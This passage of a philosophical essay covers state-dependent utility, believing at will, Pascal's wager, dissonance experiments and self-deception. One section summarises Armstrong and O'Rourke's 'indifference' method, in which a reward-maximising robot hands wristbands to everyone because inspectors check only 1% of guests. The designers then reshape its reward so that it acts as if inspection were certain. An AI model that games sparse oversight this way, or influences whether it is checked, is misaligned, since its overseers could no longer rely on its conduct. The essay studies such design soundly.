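She could try to close the gap by giving herself a fixed extra dislike of war. This would not affect her decision about shelters, and a dislike of 225 on her new scale would make her willing to pay 40 for the mission. But a weaker mission that cut the chance of war by a quarter would then be worth about 15 to her and 20 to the believer.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves that an agent's choices can determine its credences if it has enough different ways of influencing which state occurs. The proof assumes that exerting influence doesn't reduce the agent's utility, or reduces it by the same amount however the influence is used, and that the value of an outcome in a given state doesn't depend on which act led to it. Baccelli also shows that some agents who don't maximize expected utility reveal their beliefs through their choices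 even without any influence. If an expected-utility maximizer can't influence which state occurs, its choices alone don't determine its credences.

In bargaining and conflict, the uncertain event is often a decision by another party, who may be responding to the agent. Altered stakes can therefore reproduce exactly how a belief about the weather affects choices, but may reproduce only roughly the effect of a belief about what a rival will do.

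### Making a machine act as if something were impossible

Computer scientists have proposed using the same trick on artificial agents. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider agents that act to maximize a numerical reward set by their designers. They show how to make such an agent behave as if some event could never happen while its beliefs about the world stay accurate, which they call "effective disbelief".

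Their simplest example is a coin toss. An agent that was certain of tails would bet on tails at any odds. So would an agent that knew the coin was fair but received the same reward on heads whatever it bet, because its bet would affect its reward only if the coin landed tails.

To see why this works in general, let *Z* be the event and *R* the original reward, and suppose that the designers pay a constant *c* whenever *Z* happens. The agent then expects

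*c* × P(*Z*) + P(not *Z*) × (the average of *R* if *Z* does not happen).

If the agent cannot change the probability of *Z*, it can affect only the average in brackets. An agent convinced that *Z* was impossible would maximize that same average. In the mayor's terms, the designers have multiplied the stakes in *Z* by zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this to a robot that gives out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the guests are adults, and the robot judges their age correctly two times in three. It earns 1 for serving someone who has a wristband. It loses 1 each time it serves someone without one, asks for identification, or has a wristband decision corrected by a human inspector. Inspectors check only 1% of guests. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it an average of 0.99 per guest. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough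 earns about 0.50.

The designers then set the reward to zero for every guest whom no inspector checks. A guest who looks underage has a one-in-three chance of being an adult. If an inspector checks, giving this guest a wristband gains 1 with probability one third and loses 1 with probability two thirds, an average of −1/3. Refusing averages zero, so the robot refuses. It behaves as if inspectors checked everyone, although in its model of the world they still check one guest in a hundred.

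The method needs an event that the agent cannot influence. A robot that could attract or avoid inspectors might start doing so, because its reward would depend on whether they came. Even when the agent has no influence, effective disbelief differs from real disbelief if the "impossible" event visibly occurs. An agent with zero credence in *Z* can't update in the standard way, because that would mean scaling up credences that are all zero. The agent with the altered reward knows that *Z* has happened and doesn't care what it does next.

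### What a real credence would add

Suppose the mayor had the technology to install a credence of 0.8 instead, used it, and later found a record of the procedure. She would learn from the record that her confidence in war came from a machine and not from evidence, but she would learn nothing new about troop movements or treaties. If she still had her old evidence, or could gather it again, she would have good reason to go back to 0.2 and cancel the shelters.

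Whether she would do so depends on how much the machine changed. Under the standard updating rule, the record lowers her credence in war only if she considers such a record more likely in peace than in war. A thorough procedure could leave her thinking it equally likely either way, in which case her credence would stay at 0.8 after she read it. She would be following the rule, but her credence would still be unrelated to her evidence about war.

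If she altered her stakes, the record shows no mistake for her to correct, because she already thinks the chance of war is 0.2 and will say so if asked. People may find it odd to care sixteen times as much about a pound in war as in peace, but no document can show that this preference is false in the way a mortgage statement can show that a house seller has the wrong balance. A rival who wants to change her behaviour would have to change her values or pay her.

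Not everyone accepts that the two mayors have different credences. Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls the opposing camps *realists* and *constructivists*. Realists hold that credences are real psychological states that help cause a person's preferences. Constructivists think preferences come first and probabilities are only a way of describing them. The philosopher Patrick Maher, for example, called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". For a constructivist, "0.8 with ordinary stakes" and "0.2 with altered stakes" are two descriptions of the same preferences.

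Elliott is a realist, but agrees that some descriptions differ only in notation. Multiplying all of a person's credences by ten, for example, is like switching from centimetres to millimetres. He argues that a mere change of notation must convert credences by one rule and utilities by another, independent rule. The mayor's case fails this test. An outcome worth 100 to the believer in either state is worth 400 to her in war and 25 in peace, and no single rule for utilities can convert 100 into both numbers. On this view, the two descriptions fit different minds that make the same choices. A dispositionalist who counts private thoughts and feelings as part of belief would also tell them apart.

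The constructivist position is most plausible when the choices are bets on events that nobody involved can influence. But the two mayors can behave differently when choosing whether to send peace missions or what to do after finding the record, and a constructivist has to count those choices too. Realism explains the difference more simply, as the result of one mayor expecting war and the other not expecting it.

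How much this matters to other people depends on what they want to know. An enemy planning an air raid needs to know only whether the city will have shelters, and can predict that without separating her credence from her stakes. A neighbouring mayor who wants to know how likely war is would draw the wrong conclusion from the shelters, and would do better to ask her.

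## Whether one can believe by deciding to

The mayor who wanted to expect war used a machine to give herself that credence. It would have been simpler to decide to expect war, as she might decide to raise her hand. *Doxastic voluntarism* is the view that at least some beliefs are under voluntary control. Descartes held that judging something to be true is an act of will. Hobbes objected that people believe a valid proof whether they want to or not. Most philosophers now agree with Hobbes that nobody can form a belief simply by deciding to, but they disagree about why.

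### Four kinds of control

William Alston, who greatly influenced the modern debate, distinguished four kinds of control a person might have over a belief. The examples below mostly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Kind of control | Example not involving belief | Example involving belief |
|---|---|---|
| Basic voluntary control: doing something just by deciding to | Picturing a pink elephant | Believing that a mortgage balance is 250 as soon as one decides to (if anyone can) |
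| Non-basic immediate control: doing something in one go, with some cooperation from the world | Turning on a light | Forming a belief about the first word on page 3 of a book by opening it |
| Long-range control: working towards a chosen result over time | Learning an instrument | Reading only one side of a debate in order to be persuaded |
| Indirect influence: affecting the result without reliable control, and often without aiming at it | Growing more patient after having children | Seeing more of relatives with different politics, and finding that one's own views shift |

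Almost everyone accepts that people have some influence over their beliefs through what they read and whom they spend time with. Some beliefs are easy to bring about. Richard Feldman pointed out that anyone who wants to believe the lights in their office are on can flip the switch. The house seller could use this method only by actually borrowing another 50 thousand against the house, which would make the belief true. The dispute is mainly about basic control, which most writers now call direct control.

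Alston argued against direct control over belief with a thought experiment. Suppose someone offers you $500 million to start believing now that the United States is still a British colony, and you care much more about the money than about the truth. Alston thought it clear that he could not do it, and doubted that anyone could.

*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard University seminar handout, separates the "insane" view that people can choose to believe anything at any time from the view that they can choose when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Alston's example refutes the first view, and its offer of $500 million makes it hard to maintain that a strong enough practical reason would make the choice possible. But the colony claim is obviously false, so the example is weak evidence about questions that are still open. Alston thought that people who seem to choose a belief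 on such questions either have no real alternative or are only accepting the proposition as a basis for action.

Alston relied on introspection, and researchers have since tried surveys. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter found that non-philosophers mostly agreed that characters in short stories could choose what to believe. But Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt found that people describe a belief as chosen even when the character clearly acquired it indirectly. Cusimano and Goodwin found that people attribute more control over beliefs to others than to themselves. This result fits Alston's view fairly well, because people know their own evidence better than anyone else's.

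### Williams's argument and the Credamites

Alston's argument leaves open whether the inability is a quirk of human psychology. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that it is not. People can't blush at will, but we can imagine someone who blushes as easily as others hold their breath. Williams thought that we can't imagine someone who believes at will, because beliefs "aim at truth". His argument goes roughly like this:

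1. If I could acquire beliefs at will, I could acquire them whether or not they were true.
2. If I had this power, I would know that I had it.
3. To know that I had it, I would have to be able to recognise some belief of mine as one that I had acquired at will.
4. To regard a state as my belief is to take it to be true, and I cannot do that in full consciousness while knowing that I acquired it without regard to its truth.
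5. So I could never recognise a belief as one that I had acquired at will. I therefore could not know that I had the power, and so I do not have it.

The thought "The balance is 250, and I think so only because thinking so is profitable" seems to undermine itself, but Barbara Winters found several gaps in the argument. *Deciding to Believe Redux* (Buckareff, 2014) goes through them in detail. The most important is that people can keep a belief for reasons other than those that first led them to it. Suppose the seller willed himself to believe the balance was 250, and the bank then reminded him of a second loan that brought it to exactly that figure. He could know how the belief began and still hold it without strain. Winters also argued that people can have an ability without knowing it, and can learn of it from other people's reports.

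Winters replaced Williams's claim with a more modest one. She held that nobody can believe *p* while also thinking that their belief in *p* arose and continues independently of whether *p* is true. This leaves open the possibility of acquiring a belief at will, provided that the believer is afterwards unaware of the belief's origin or thinks that something better now supports it.

Jonathan Bennett imagined a community that meets this condition. The people of Credam sometimes think, "I don't believe this, but it would be good if I did", will themselves to believe it, and immediately forget having done so. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes acquires beliefs this way, but can't identify any belief he still holds as an example. Williams thought it impossible to know one had this power without being able to identify an example.

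Bennett placed limits on the Credamites' power. They can acquire only a belief for which they already had some evidence and which they could sanely have favoured. They cannot acquire it if the forgetting would force them to rearrange many other beliefs. If someone later tells a Credamite what he did, he either rejects the evidence or loses the belief. A Credamite house seller with a vague memory of a second loan might therefore come to believe the figure of 250, but one who had read the mortgage statement that morning probably could not.

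Bennett agreed with Williams that belief is involuntary, but admitted that he could not explain why. He did not intend the Credamites as a defence of voluntarism.

### Two repairs

Buckareff repairs the argument by limiting it to agents who consciously come to believe *p* at once, for practical reasons alone. He argues that if an agent could consciously carry out an intention to believe *p* immediately, then the agent could come to believe *p* for practical reasons alone while fully aware of doing so. But no agent can do this, so no agent can consciously carry out such an intention.

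Buckareff supports the claim about practical reasons by appealing to the *transparency* of belief. When people ask themselves whether they believe *p*, they answer by considering whether *p* is true. A seller who has thought only about profit can say whether believing that the balance is 250 would be profitable, but he has not begun to answer whether the balance is 250. Buckareff concludes that the seller would form the intention to believe it but not the belief. Winters's objection doesn't apply here, because it concerns what people can think about a belief they already have, and on Buckareff's account the seller never acquires the belief.

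However, the claim that nobody can consciously come to believe something for practical reasons alone is very close to the conclusion, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already accept Buckareff's account of belief. He also acknowledges that the argument does not cover an agent who believes for both practical and evidential reasons.

Kieran Setiya's repair deals with the Credamites' amnesia. *Belief and Evidence* (Schultheis 2018) reconstructs it. Setiya defines believing at will as forming a belief intentionally while thinking throughout that one's resulting confidence would be unjustified. He holds that people who do something intentionally believe that they are doing it (or something else as a means to it). Forming a belief means becoming more confident, and someone who is becoming more confident has already become a little more confident. So before forgetting anything, a person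 who believed at will would be confident of something while considering that confidence unjustified, which Setiya thinks is impossible.

In *Believing at Will* (2009), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi objects that Setiya's premises describe an ideally rational mind and not every possible one. She describes someone in an affair who is convinced that their lover will leave his or her spouse, and is fully aware that the conviction is groundless. This is irrational, but people seem to do it. The example also counts against Winters's modest claim, at least if the person can see that nothing connected with the truth sustains the conviction. Hieronymi adds that people can flirt or take revenge intentionally without admitting to themselves that they are doing so.

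### Hieronymi's argument

Hieronymi's own argument depends on which question a reason helps to answer. An earlier paper, *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi 2004), describes a terrible liar whose life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is innocent. The witness, who does not think the butler is innocent, has an excellent reason to want to believe it. But finding this reason convincing only means thinking that it would be good to believe the butler is innocent.

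On Hieronymi's account, to believe *p* is to have settled the question whether *p*, so believers can be asked for reasons that bear on *p*. To act intentionally is to settle whether to do something, and people can do that for any reason they find good enough. They can raise a hand to win a bet or make a joke. To believe *p* at will, they would have to settle whether *p* by being convinced by reasons that they do not think settle it. Hieronymi compares this to trying to subtract two by adding one.

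A decision could still *cause* a belief. Hieronymi replies that the belief would then be the product of an action, as soup is the product of soup-making. She imagines a Credamite who decides to believe *p* but whose special power fails. We could ask him why he thought the belief worth having, but not why he thinks *p* is true, because he doesn't yet think so. By contrast, someone who decides to make soup must already be able to say why it is worth making, even if they never make it.

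On this view, how quickly the belief arrives makes no difference. A god who could produce soup by decree would find cooking easier than people do, but the god's cooking would be no more voluntary than theirs. The Credamites make themselves believe without intermediate steps. Hieronymi accepts that creatures with the right mental equipment could do that, and denies only that it amounts to believing at will.

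This makes her conclusion less discouraging for the house seller than it sounds. She allows that the limits Bennett described might be all that interests someone who only wants to engineer beliefs. The seller wants a higher price, and it makes no difference to him whether philosophers count his belief as an action or as the product of one.

Setiya distinguished believing, a state like being tall, from forming a belief, which is something a person can complete. He objected that if Hieronymi's argument were sound, nobody could even intend to form a belief. Yet someone can surely intend to form a certain belief next month without having thought about how.

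Hieronymi accepts the consequence. If "forming a belief" means answering the question whether *p*, she says, then nobody can intend to do it, though people can intend to investigate the question or to cause themselves to believe a particular answer. Setiya's planner would presumably be intending to cause the belief. She thinks the same limit applies to intentions. A person whose partner is upset that they have no intention of marrying cannot form the intention just to relieve the distress, if the distress does not seem a good enough reason to marry. (The toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a prize for intending to drink something unpleasant, makes use of the same limit.)

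The two philosophers partly disagree about what to call an intention, but they agree that a person can take steps now that will lead to a belief later.

### Choosing when the evidence is balanced

Many defenders of voluntarism accept that nobody can believe the colony claim for money, and look for cases where the evidence leaves room for choice. Carl Ginet describes a driver fifty miles into a trip who decides to believe that she locked the front door, a juror who decides to believe that the defendant is guilty, and a poker player who decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing. Each has some evidence for the belief, but not enough to compel it. Nickel (2010) argues in *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis* that a person with adequate but inconclusive evidence can either believe or suspend judgement, and that the choice can express the person's character.

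In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Blake Roeber describes a person walking towards a sign. From far away the sign is a blur, and the walker should have no opinion about what it says. From two feet away, the walker should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber argues that somewhere in between, the evidence supports believing and suspending judgement equally well, and that none of the standard objections shows why the walker couldn't believe at will at that point.

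Some philosophers deny that evidence ever allows more than one rational response. Roeber replies that if they are right, beliefs chosen in this way would be irrational, but people could still choose them. Whether a person can choose a belief depends on whether they *think* the evidence leaves the question open.

This defence is compatible with the idea that belief aims at truth. Schultheis compares believing with spelling. People who know how to spell "cemetery" can't try to spell it correctly by writing "cemetary". But someone who has forgotten, and thinks the two spellings equally likely, can toss a coin to pick one and still be trying to spell the word correctly. Similarly, someone who thinks the evidence permits both belief and disbelief in God might toss a coin and believe accordingly. This person would not expect the resulting belief to be unjustified, so Setiya's argument does not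 rule out forming a belief this way.

These cases are weaker evidence that people can believe at will if the people in them are doing something other than believing. The driver who "decides" that she locked the door may have decided only to stop worrying and drive on. Shepherd argues in *Intending, believing, and supposing at will* that what people do at will is often to suppose something. One test would be to offer the driver a bet at long odds on whether the door is locked. If she hesitates as much as she would have before deciding, she probably changed her plans but not her opinion.

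Other philosophers argue that people can voluntarily control some beliefs through doubt. In an example from Brian Weatherson, a football fan refuses to go to the cinema because his team, eight goals down with fifteen minutes left, might still come back. After his housemates tease him, he stops taking that possibility seriously and comes to believe that the team will lose. Danny Frederick goes further and argues that people can give up any belief they are aware of by doubting it without reason, and recover it by dismissing the doubt. The house seller could use doubt to make money, since he profits from being unsure whether he owes 200 or 250. But he would have to take seriously the chance that the bank's records understate his debt while ignoring the chance that they overstate it, and he has no evidence for treating the two differently.

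### Freedom and justification

Matthias Steup defends a different kind of voluntarism, based on compatibilism. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determine it, as long as it meets conditions such as responding to the agent's reasons. Steup argues that most beliefs meet the same conditions, since they respond to evidence. He calls it "chauvinism" to say that responding to practical reasons makes a person free while responding to evidential ones does not.

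Sharon Ryan uses a similar idea against Alston's example. She imagines driving past a mother and child at the roadside. She could not bring herself to run them over, even for a million dollars, yet she refrains freely. So the fact that people can't believe something absurd for money does not show that their actual beliefs are unfree. Ryan may well be right, but this kind of freedom doesn't help the house seller. On Steup's account, his belief that he owes 200 is free because it follows the evidence, but he wants a belief that goes against the evidence.

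Susanna Rinard's defence of practical reasons helps the seller more. In *Equal Treatment for Belief* she argues that what one should believe is settled in the same way as what one should do. If the profit is large enough and the false belief does little harm, the seller may be fully justified in believing in 250. But a person can have good reason to do something they cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Barry Maguire and Jack Woods, who hold that all authoritative reasons for belief are practical, acknowledge that future work on voluntarism could undermine their view. If "ought" implies "can", the seller ought to believe in 250 only if he has some way of doing so.

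### Control over credences

Most of this literature is about outright belief, and the encyclopedia describes voluntary control over credences as "underexplored". The difference matters to the seller because his lowest acceptable price depends on his credences. Suppose he finds two mortgage statements, one for 200 and one for 250, and can't tell which is current. His credence in each figure is one half. On the assumptions used earlier, the lowest price he will accept is 225, and his expected gain is 18.75 if the true balance is 200. Like Ginet's driver, he then decides to believe something, in his case that the balance is 250. If his credence stays at one half, his lowest price stays at 225 and the decision earns him nothing. If his credence rises to 1, he will accept no less than 250, and his expected gain when the true balance is 200 rises to 25, but he is then far more confident than the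 statements justify.

Buckareff's account of such decisions suggests the less profitable outcome. He accepts that a person who is stuck can end deliberation by making a judgement, but he thinks the resulting belief will be only as strong as the person's reasons for it.

The arguments against believing at will mostly carry over to credences. Setiya's argument is already about confidence. Hieronymi's carries over if we replace the question of whether *p* is true with "How likely is *p*?", because the benefit of being confident doesn't bear on that question either.

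A credence can be more or less accurate, though not true or false. One standard measure takes the distance between the credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), squares it, and subtracts the result from 1. A mayor with a credence of 0.2 that there will be a war can use it to calculate how accurate she expects any credence to be. She expects her own to score 0.84 on average, and a credence of 0.8 to score 0.48. Even moving to 0.21 would lower the expected score, though only by 0.0001. On this measure and others like it, anyone whose credences obey the rules of probability expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. If people can change a credence intentionally only by aiming at accuracy, as Schultheis suggests an opponent of voluntarism might argue, then the mayor cannot intentionally change hers.

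The argument assumes that she has a precise credence. Many people have no exact credence that they will fall ill in the next six months, and at most one could say that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Schultheis argues that someone with a vague opinion of this kind does not expect it to be more accurate than every alternative. For example, a vague credence might be spread evenly over the range from 0.4 to 0.6. If it is given the score of its midpoint, it does as well as a precise 0.5. If it is given the average score of all the credences in the range, it gets about 0.747 whatever happens, while a precise 0.5 gets 0.75. If it is given the whole set of scores, neither opinion counts as more accurate than the other. In each case, people could change to 0.5 without expecting to become less accurate, so they might be able to do it by tossing a coin.

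If a coin toss can settle which credence someone adopts, money presumably can too. Suppose the seller's statements are so smudged that his credence that the balance is 250 spans the whole range from 0.1 to 0.6, with the rest on 200. If the true balance is 200, settling on 0.1 would give him an expected gain of 4.75, and settling on 0.6 would give him 21. Schultheis's argument removes one obstacle to his choosing 0.6, but it doesn't show that people can choose their credences in this way. It also doesn't help a seller with a legible statement, whose credence in 200 is already close to 1.

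### What a change of memory would allow

None of these arguments rules out an agent making itself believe something by changing its memories. Buckareff's applies only to an agent that comes to believe consciously, immediately and for practical reasons alone. A seller with Wei Dai's memory-altering technology could erase his memories of the figure of 200 and of his plan to deceive himself, and insert a memory of reading 250 on the statement. He would wake up believing the figure was 250 because he seemed to remember good evidence for it. Hieronymi mentions self-induced amnesia as one way people might bring themselves to believe something, and Setiya does not count hiring a hypnotist to produce a belief as believing at will.

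If Winters is right, the seller would afterwards need to think that something connected with the truth supports his belief, so erasing 200 and inserting a bare conviction would not be enough. The false memory would also have to fit the other things he knows, such as his monthly payments and the original size of the loan, or he would have to alter those memories too.

Hieronymi describes a belief as a person's present answer to a question, rather than something stored in the mind like a finished lecture on a hard drive. If she is right, an inserted figure would give the seller a lasting belief only if he still arrived at 250 whenever he thought about the balance.

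He might not arrive at 250 if he knew that he owned the technology and was about to sell a house, because he would have reason to suspect any remembered figure that was so profitable. He could avoid the suspicion by forgetting the technology as well, but then he would not know how to restore his memory after the sale.

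## Acting on a belief until one holds it

People who can't edit their own memories can still try a slower method, which the French mathematician Blaise Pascal recommended in the seventeenth century. Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent, because a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses little if God does not. Some people accept this argument but still don't believe. Pascal told them to copy people who had once been in the same position, "taking holy water, having masses said", and promised that this would make them believe "quite naturally". *“Believing at will is possible”−or is it?* notes that he assumed, without asking why, that people cannot choose their beliefs directly.

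The delay between acting and believing helps with one of the difficulties. The philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures argues that to carry out a plan to believe something, a person must abandon the point of view from which they made the plan, because the belief looks unjustified from there. This is a problem for someone who wants to decide and believe in a single step. Pascal's unbeliever doesn't need grounds for the creed when they first go to church, as long as something seems to support it by the time they believe it.

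The house seller could follow Pascal's advice by budgeting and talking as if he owed 250. The mayor who wants to expect war could hold air-raid drills and spend her evenings with generals.

### How behaviour might change belief

Behaving like a believer changes the evidence a person comes across. A regular churchgoer hears sermons, meets sincere believers and has less time to talk to atheists. *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) reviews research on how people handle such evidence. People who are testing an idea tend to look for instances that confirm it, and vivid information affects them more than it should. Both tendencies can occur without a wish to believe, though such a wish can strengthen them.

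Habit may also play a part. Pascal expected the rituals to work on a person's "animal reactions", and repetition can make a response automatic. But the response need not be a belief, as the tourist on the glass floor shows. A churchgoer could learn to feel awe at the altar while remaining an atheist.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people find out what they believe partly by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. Someone who notices that they go to mass every week may conclude that they must believe in it. Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* instead emphasizes the discomfort people feel when they have thoughts that clash, such as "I don't believe this" and "I keep telling people it is true". They can't take back what they have said, so they may change their opinion to fit it.

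On both theories, acting as if one believes is less likely to produce belief when one does it for a reward. An observer who knew that a man went to church for money would not infer that he had faith, so on Bem's theory the man should not infer it either. On Festinger's theory, the money explains why he goes, so he has less conflict between his actions and his beliefs to resolve. Pascal's unbeliever goes to church in the hope of an infinite reward, so on either theory his reason for going is about the least likely to lead him to believe.

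### Paying people to say what they do not think

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested the prediction that larger rewards change opinions less, using 71 male students at Stanford. The theory says that total dissonance depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the weight of everything that clashes with what a person has said and *C* is the weight of everything that fits it, including any payment. A larger payment raises *C*, which lowers dissonance, so the person's opinion should change less.

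Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the tasks had been enjoyable and exciting. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not been asked to lie, −0.05 in the $20 group, and +1.35 in the $1 group.

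The experiment became a classic, but each group had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith also dropped 11 others from the analysis, 7 of them from the $1 group. Two of the seven had told the assistant that the tasks were boring, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later. Students like these were probably the least likely to persuade themselves that they had enjoyed the pegs, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 group's average rating.

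Later experimenters mostly varied freedom of choice instead of money. On the standard view, people who feel free to refuse can't blame anyone else for what they say, so they should change their opinions more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports by far the largest test of this idea, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for an unpopular policy, at nearly every university an increase in tuition fees. Experimenters told one of these groups to write, and reminded the other that taking part was voluntary. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. Most students had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier. The table shows the averages after exclusions.

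| | How free students felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Being free to refuse made no difference to the students' opinions, but writing arguments for higher fees shifted them by about half a point on a nine-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The 1983 experiment that the laboratories modeled their study on had only 10 people per group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Even after writing the arguments, the average student still firmly opposed higher fees.

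It is not clear why writing had any effect. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other topics. Dissonance theory predicts this discomfort, while Bem's theory does not involve it. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy, so discomfort does not seem to have caused the change. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Older experiments by Janis and King, which Festinger and Carlsmith describe, are consistent with this explanation. People who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved further towards it than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one.

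Pauer and colleagues (2024) defend the standard view in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*. They sorted the same students by how free they said they had felt, and found that the essay changed opinions only among those who reported a lot of freedom. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that students with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and also be less likely to change them. Other critics noted that even the students instructed to write the essay felt moderately free. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier experiments that were reported as support for the theory even though such students had felt freer still. They agree that one failed replication does not disprove cognitive dissonance. But most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 30 people per group, so the older evidence for the effect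 of choice is weak too.

Five minutes of writing is a poor substitute for years of religious observance. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* draws on research about longer commitments and finds little sign that people come to justify what they have gone through. For example, fraternities that haze their new members are no more united than others. However, conscripts have no choice about serving, unlike Pascal's unbeliever, who goes to church willingly.

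The house seller has another reason to be cautious. These experiments measured opinions about whether a task was enjoyable or a policy was a good idea. He wants to change his belief about a number on his bank statement, and that kind of belief is much less open to persuasion.

### Producing a good sign about oneself

Sometimes people change their behaviour to draw a pleasant conclusion from it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 students to keep a forearm in cold water as long as they could bear. The students then heard that there were supposedly two types of heart, one of which went with a longer life, and that exercise would reveal which type a person had. Some heard that people with the healthier type could stand more cold after exercise, and others that they could stand less. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms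 back in the water.

Most of the 38 participants endured the cold water for longer if they thought that was a sign of a healthy heart, and gave up sooner if they thought the opposite. Changing how long they lasted does not improve their hearts, so in effect they were cheating on their own medical test. According to Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology site, 29 of them denied having tried to do this, and 60% of those 29 thought they had the healthier heart. According to Dinámicas Grupales, another such site, only 20% of the nine who admitted it thought so, which would be about two people. The Stanford University News Service reports Tversky's explanation that denying the attempt to oneself is "an essential step" towards concluding that one is healthy.

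In a second experiment, with 315 students, Quattrone and Tversky found that more people said they would vote if they could imagine that their voting would lead like-minded people to vote too, although the actual influence of their own vote was the same either way. The psychologists later compared this reasoning with that of Calvinists, who believed God had already decided whom to save but did good works as a sign that they were among the chosen. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that a Calvinist might try even harder than a Catholic, because a single sin would show that he was not chosen.

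Later researchers have studied how people hide their own effort from themselves. In an experiment in *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated to get a good sign about the future of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people can do this only when it is unclear whether they are controlling the result or merely observing it. Nobody knows exactly how long they would have kept an arm in cold water without trying, but the house seller knows that he began to budget for a debt of 250 on the day he thought of the plan.

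### Two paradoxes and three answers

The students who denied trying seem to have deceived themselves, and philosophers have struggled to explain how anyone can do that. In an ordinary lie, the liar knows the truth and the victim believes something false. If self-deception works the same way, a self-deceiver believes *p* and not-*p* at the same time, which is called the *static paradox*. The *dynamic paradox* is about how a person could get into that state. A deception usually fails if the victim knows about the plan, and in self-deception the victim is the person who made the plan.

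Donald Davidson accepted that people can hold conflicting beliefs, and explained this by supposing boundaries within the mind. In *Deception and Division* (1985), he describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has good reason to think he will fail again. Because this thought is painful, Carlos has a motive to concentrate on more cheerful ones until he believes he will pass. Davidson holds that Carlos can believe each of two conflicting things without believing both together, because he keeps them apart. This answers the static paradox better than the dynamic one, because Carlos still has to put up the boundary without noticing what he is hiding from himself. An agent able to rewrite itself might put up such a boundary deliberately.

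Mele thinks that both paradoxes come from taking the comparison with lying too seriously. He imagines a man, Sam, whose wife, Sally, has started coming home late, finds excuses to go out after dinner, and has been seen at the theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam doesn't want to believe that she is having an affair. He reasons that if she were, she would hide it, so her public outings with Jones must be innocent. His wish has biased how he treats the evidence, so he keeps a false belief that the evidence counts against. Mele thinks this is enough for self-deception, even if Sam never believed the truth or intended to deceive himself.

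In an experiment on this kind of bias, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than other women did, and much less convincing than men did. When Kunda made the danger sound milder, heavy consumers were as convinced as light ones. The heavy consumers may have read the frightening version more critically, or less carefully, without intending to protect any belief.

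Mele explains the cold-water experiment in a similar way. The students wanted good news and knew what would count as such, and this could have led them to hold on longer without believing, even unconsciously, that they were trying to. He is also unimpressed by experiments in which people failed to recognise a recording of their own voice while their skin responded as if they had. The skin response might show only that the body is sensitive to the voice, and other researchers found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances.

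In *Self-Deception as Pretense* (2007), Tamar Gendler argues instead that self-deceivers never acquire the false belief. They still believe the truth, but they pretend otherwise, and the pretense fills their thoughts and guides much of what they do, as a belief normally would. Unlike the bluffing poker player, they do not keep in mind that they are pretending. This removes the static paradox, because only one of the two conflicting attitudes is a belief. On Gendler's account, the true belief can guide their actions again when enough depends on it. A house seller who had deceived himself in this way might therefore spend weeks talking about his debt of 250 and still accept 210 when the buyer made a final offer.

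### Sending signals to oneself

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, think that Mele's account misses how fragile self-deception can be. They describe a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work but told friends that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one of them laughed and said she never would, she threw a glass of sherry in his face, whereas someone who was merely biased could have stayed calm.

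Their model distinguishes three levels of belief. *Deep belief* drives what people do and say, but people have little direct access to it. *Stated belief* is what they say. *Experienced belief* is what they conclude about their deep belief after observing their own words and actions. A person chooses the statement or action *x* with the highest total value,

*V*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + λ*N*(*x*).

Here *u*(*x*) is the ordinary payoff the person expects from *x*, given their deep belief. *N*(*x*) is how welcome they will find the conclusion they draw from having chosen *x*, and λ is the weight they give to such good news. They attempt self-deception when the second term leads them to choose something they would not choose based on the first alone.

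Whether the attempt works depends on how people interpret their own words. If the student takes hers at face value, hearing herself promise to finish will reassure her. If she allows for her wish to be reassured, the promise will mean little to her. But in the model she may go on making it anyway, because "I will finish this year" is weak evidence that she will, while saying "I won't finish" would convince her that she won't.

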